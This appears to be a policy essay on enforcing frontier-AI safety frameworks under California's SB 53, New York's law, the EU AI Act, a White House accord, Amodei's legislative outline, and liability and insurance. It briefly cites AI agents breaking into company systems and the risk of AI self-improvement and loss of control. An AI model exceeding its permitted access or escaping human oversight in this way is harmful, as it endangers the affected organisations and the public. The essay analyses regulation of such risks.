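| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can an official stop a model? | No such power in the law | No such power over unsafe models | Yes, on the European market |
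| When did it start? | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum European fine of $600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of that revenue. Fines for many violations could add up, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity, but the American fines alone are a weak deterrent for a company this size.

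The European law mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, so it may not apply to a model that an American developer uses only internally, such as the one involved in OpenAI's Medicare breach. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but it can act on a worrying summary only through the courts.

### Rewriting the promise

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until outside experts have attacked the safeguards for 200 hours without success. On March 1 the experts break through. The developer replaces the promise with one to "conduct appropriate testing", and on March 20 it releases the model.

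If the developer had released the model under the old text, California could have sued it for breaking its own framework. Under the new text, it probably complies. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public might not see the change until March 31, eleven days after the release. The attorney general could argue that the weaker text did not take effect until the developer published it, or that the justification was misleading. But no California official has to approve the change, and an honest justification such as "our competitors test less" would meet the requirement.

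New York's law would work much the same way from 2027. Its new office could demand to see the framework and might notice the change sooner. The office can write rules to carry out the law, but a rule setting a minimum amount of testing would go well beyond the reporting requirements the law mentions, and developers would probably challenge it in court.

In Europe, a signatory would have to give the AI Office the new framework within five business days. More importantly, the developer would still have to mitigate the risk, whatever its framework said. The Commission could decide that "appropriate testing" was inadequate and demand stronger safeguards or withdraw the model. The Commission would have to defend that judgment, and the developer would argue that no agreed standard requires 200 hours. A nuclear operator that wanted to relax a safety limit in its license would need the NRC's permission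 first.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks also encourages vague writing. The developer that promised 200 hours took on more legal risk than a competitor that never promised a number. Stelling and colleagues had already found many frameworks full of phrases such as "may consider", and SB 53 gives companies' lawyers another reason to add them.

The duty still has some value, because a company has to change a promise openly instead of quietly ignoring it. Customers, journalists and employees can compare the two versions. When Anthropic narrowed its biological-weapons threshold in May 2026, outsiders noticed and criticized the change. But Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for legal compliance, so a change to a company's better-known framework may not alter the text that the state can enforce.

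### The first cases against OpenAI

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a promise of this kind. It said OpenAI had released its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control over its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This would only have embarrassed OpenAI before SB 53, but it may now be a violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so the Midas Project cannot sue.

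At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of his ongoing investigation into the Hugging Face break-in (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena gave the state some of the investigative power that SB 53's reporting system lacks.

In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. The state calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a community's safety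 or comfort. A state can bring such a claim without an AI-specific law, and a court can order the defendant to stop the nuisance as well as pay. If California wins, public nuisance law, which is much older than AI, may prove a stronger tool than AI-specific law. These are still allegations, though, and a court may take years to decide them.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reported on August 24 in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The legislature's session ended a week later, which left little time to change the law in 2026.

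*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), says that how California carries out SB 53 will matter in other places. Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York modeled its law closely on SB 53, and Illinois went further by requiring annual outside audits.

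Congress could preempt, or override, all of these laws. SB 53, by its own terms, gives way to any federal law that preempts it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

### The White House accord

Trump responded to the incidents of 2026 with September's White House accord. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for four layers at each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that sees all the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

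The AI accord's layers of checks closely resemble those American public companies use for their accounts, but financial auditing is backed by law. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord has no equivalent board or criminal penalty.

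Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The signatories accept that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law. They disagreed about what should come next. According to Basu, Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models that developers submit voluntarily, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Its technical work resembles a regulator's, but it cannot refuse permission.

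### Amodei's outline and its critics

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarizes the five principles in the outline for federal legislation that Amodei published on November 30. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or organizations they license would test the models. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps by making developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The last principle would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

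The second principle makes the most important change by letting the government block a model's release, or its internal training or use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure so that they could not decide arbitrarily or in secret. This would be the first American equivalent for AI of the NRC's power to refuse. Stanton's summary mentions no penalty for breaking the rules and no independent investigator, so Congress would still have to answer at least two of the five enforcement questions.

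Amodei argued that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one careless company could endanger the public. Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which set a much higher bar for government action. The government could have blocked a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses the same figures to define the risks that developers must assess and disclose. The Next Web reported that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to revise.

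The November outline met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the regulated industry. Critics use the term for two nearly opposite worries: that Anthropic wants rules so heavy that smaller competitors cannot afford them, or that it wants rules so light that they change little for Anthropic while making the public feel safer.

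The first worry applies poorly to the existing American laws, because their main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. It would be more serious if Congress made tests mandatory and set the revenue threshold too low, or set none. The second worry applies more to the leaked draft than to the November outline, since a government that can stop Anthropic's training runs would change a great deal for the company.

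Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. ABC News reported similar suspicions about the companies' motives, since both were preparing to go public. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years. A rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so motive alone does not settle whether the rule is good. But the companies' motives are a reason for Congress to get its technical advice from people the developers do not pay.

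In his September essay, Amodei likened METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. The power to block models in the November outline answers part of his objection.

Other critics think the outline asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the outline a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because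 authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right, even a domestic regulator as strong as the NRC would not be enough.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can also make developers pay for the harm they cause, even if no regulator predicted it. Neither California's law nor New York's gives accident victims a new right to sue. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that California's bill lost liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. But both states left existing law in place, so victims can still bring ordinary claims, such as negligence.

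One advantage of a negligence claim over SB 53 is that a court does not have to accept the industry's own standard. In 1928, two American tugboats without working radios missed warnings of a storm and lost the coal barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the two tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court could similarly find a developer negligent even if it followed its framework and its competitors did no better.

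Victims would still have to show that the model contributed to their injury. This is easier when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers than when a terrorist combines a model's advice with textbooks and help from other people. New York's law explicitly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible.

Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but if the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $100 million a year. A developer that considered only its own losses would spend a tenth as much on prevention as the risk justified.

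The nuclear industry reduces this problem with compulsory insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, the operator of a large American plant must buy about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. The law also caps the industry's liability at about that total, so the public or the government could bear any loss above it.

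Congress could create a similar pool for frontier developers. Premiums would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, if insurers could tell good safeguards from bad ones. That may be possible for break-ins by AI agents, which have already happened several times and leave records. Insurers have no such records for an engineered pandemic and could hardly cover one. Liability and insurance could therefore handle many of the smaller harms, but the developers' frameworks mainly address catastrophes, for which a regulator that can act beforehand is much more useful.

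Europe will soon rely more on liability. A revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products sold from December 9, 2026, people injured by one will have to show that it was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover every kind of loss.

### Drafts of a law or substitutes for one

Developers' frameworks have influenced legislation. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that the state needed mandatory reporting because not every company's reporting was good enough. The law's vocabulary of thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments resembles that of Anthropic's first policy. Europe's Code calls for the same kind of document. This supports Amodei's 2023 claim that such policies could be prototypes for regulation.

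Amodei also thinks good practices can spread without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. They have a real incentive to do so because they compete hard for staff. This incentive works best for practices that candidates can see and like, and it would probably do little for an expensive security measure that delays everyone's work.

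Aviation offers a precedent for turning an industry's document into a public rule. The FAA accepts the industry's DO-178C software standard but can refuse the next version. California has adopted AI developers' safety frameworks without reserving the power to refuse new versions.

The other reading is that frameworks let politicians avoid regulating. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and he could cite the accord in support. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that developers need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest. Even the state laws can partly substitute for regulation, because a voter who hears that California regulates frontier AI may not realize that the developers write most of the rules.

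It is hard to show that the frameworks prevented a stronger law. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, almost a year after Anthropic published its first framework. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying. Voluntary frameworks may have made the veto easier to defend, but many opponents objected to the bill for other reasons, such as its possible effect on startups and on developers who publish their models' weights.

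The evidence so far supports the first reading on what the documents contain and the second on the powers to enforce them. American legislators adopted the developers' thresholds and reports, but New York removed the one requirement that would have let a court judge whether a model was too dangerous to deploy. Only the European Union backed the documents with a power to withdraw a model, and it has not yet shown how it will use that power.

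Congress may have another chance after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. They have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so creating a federal regulator would then require substantial Republican support.
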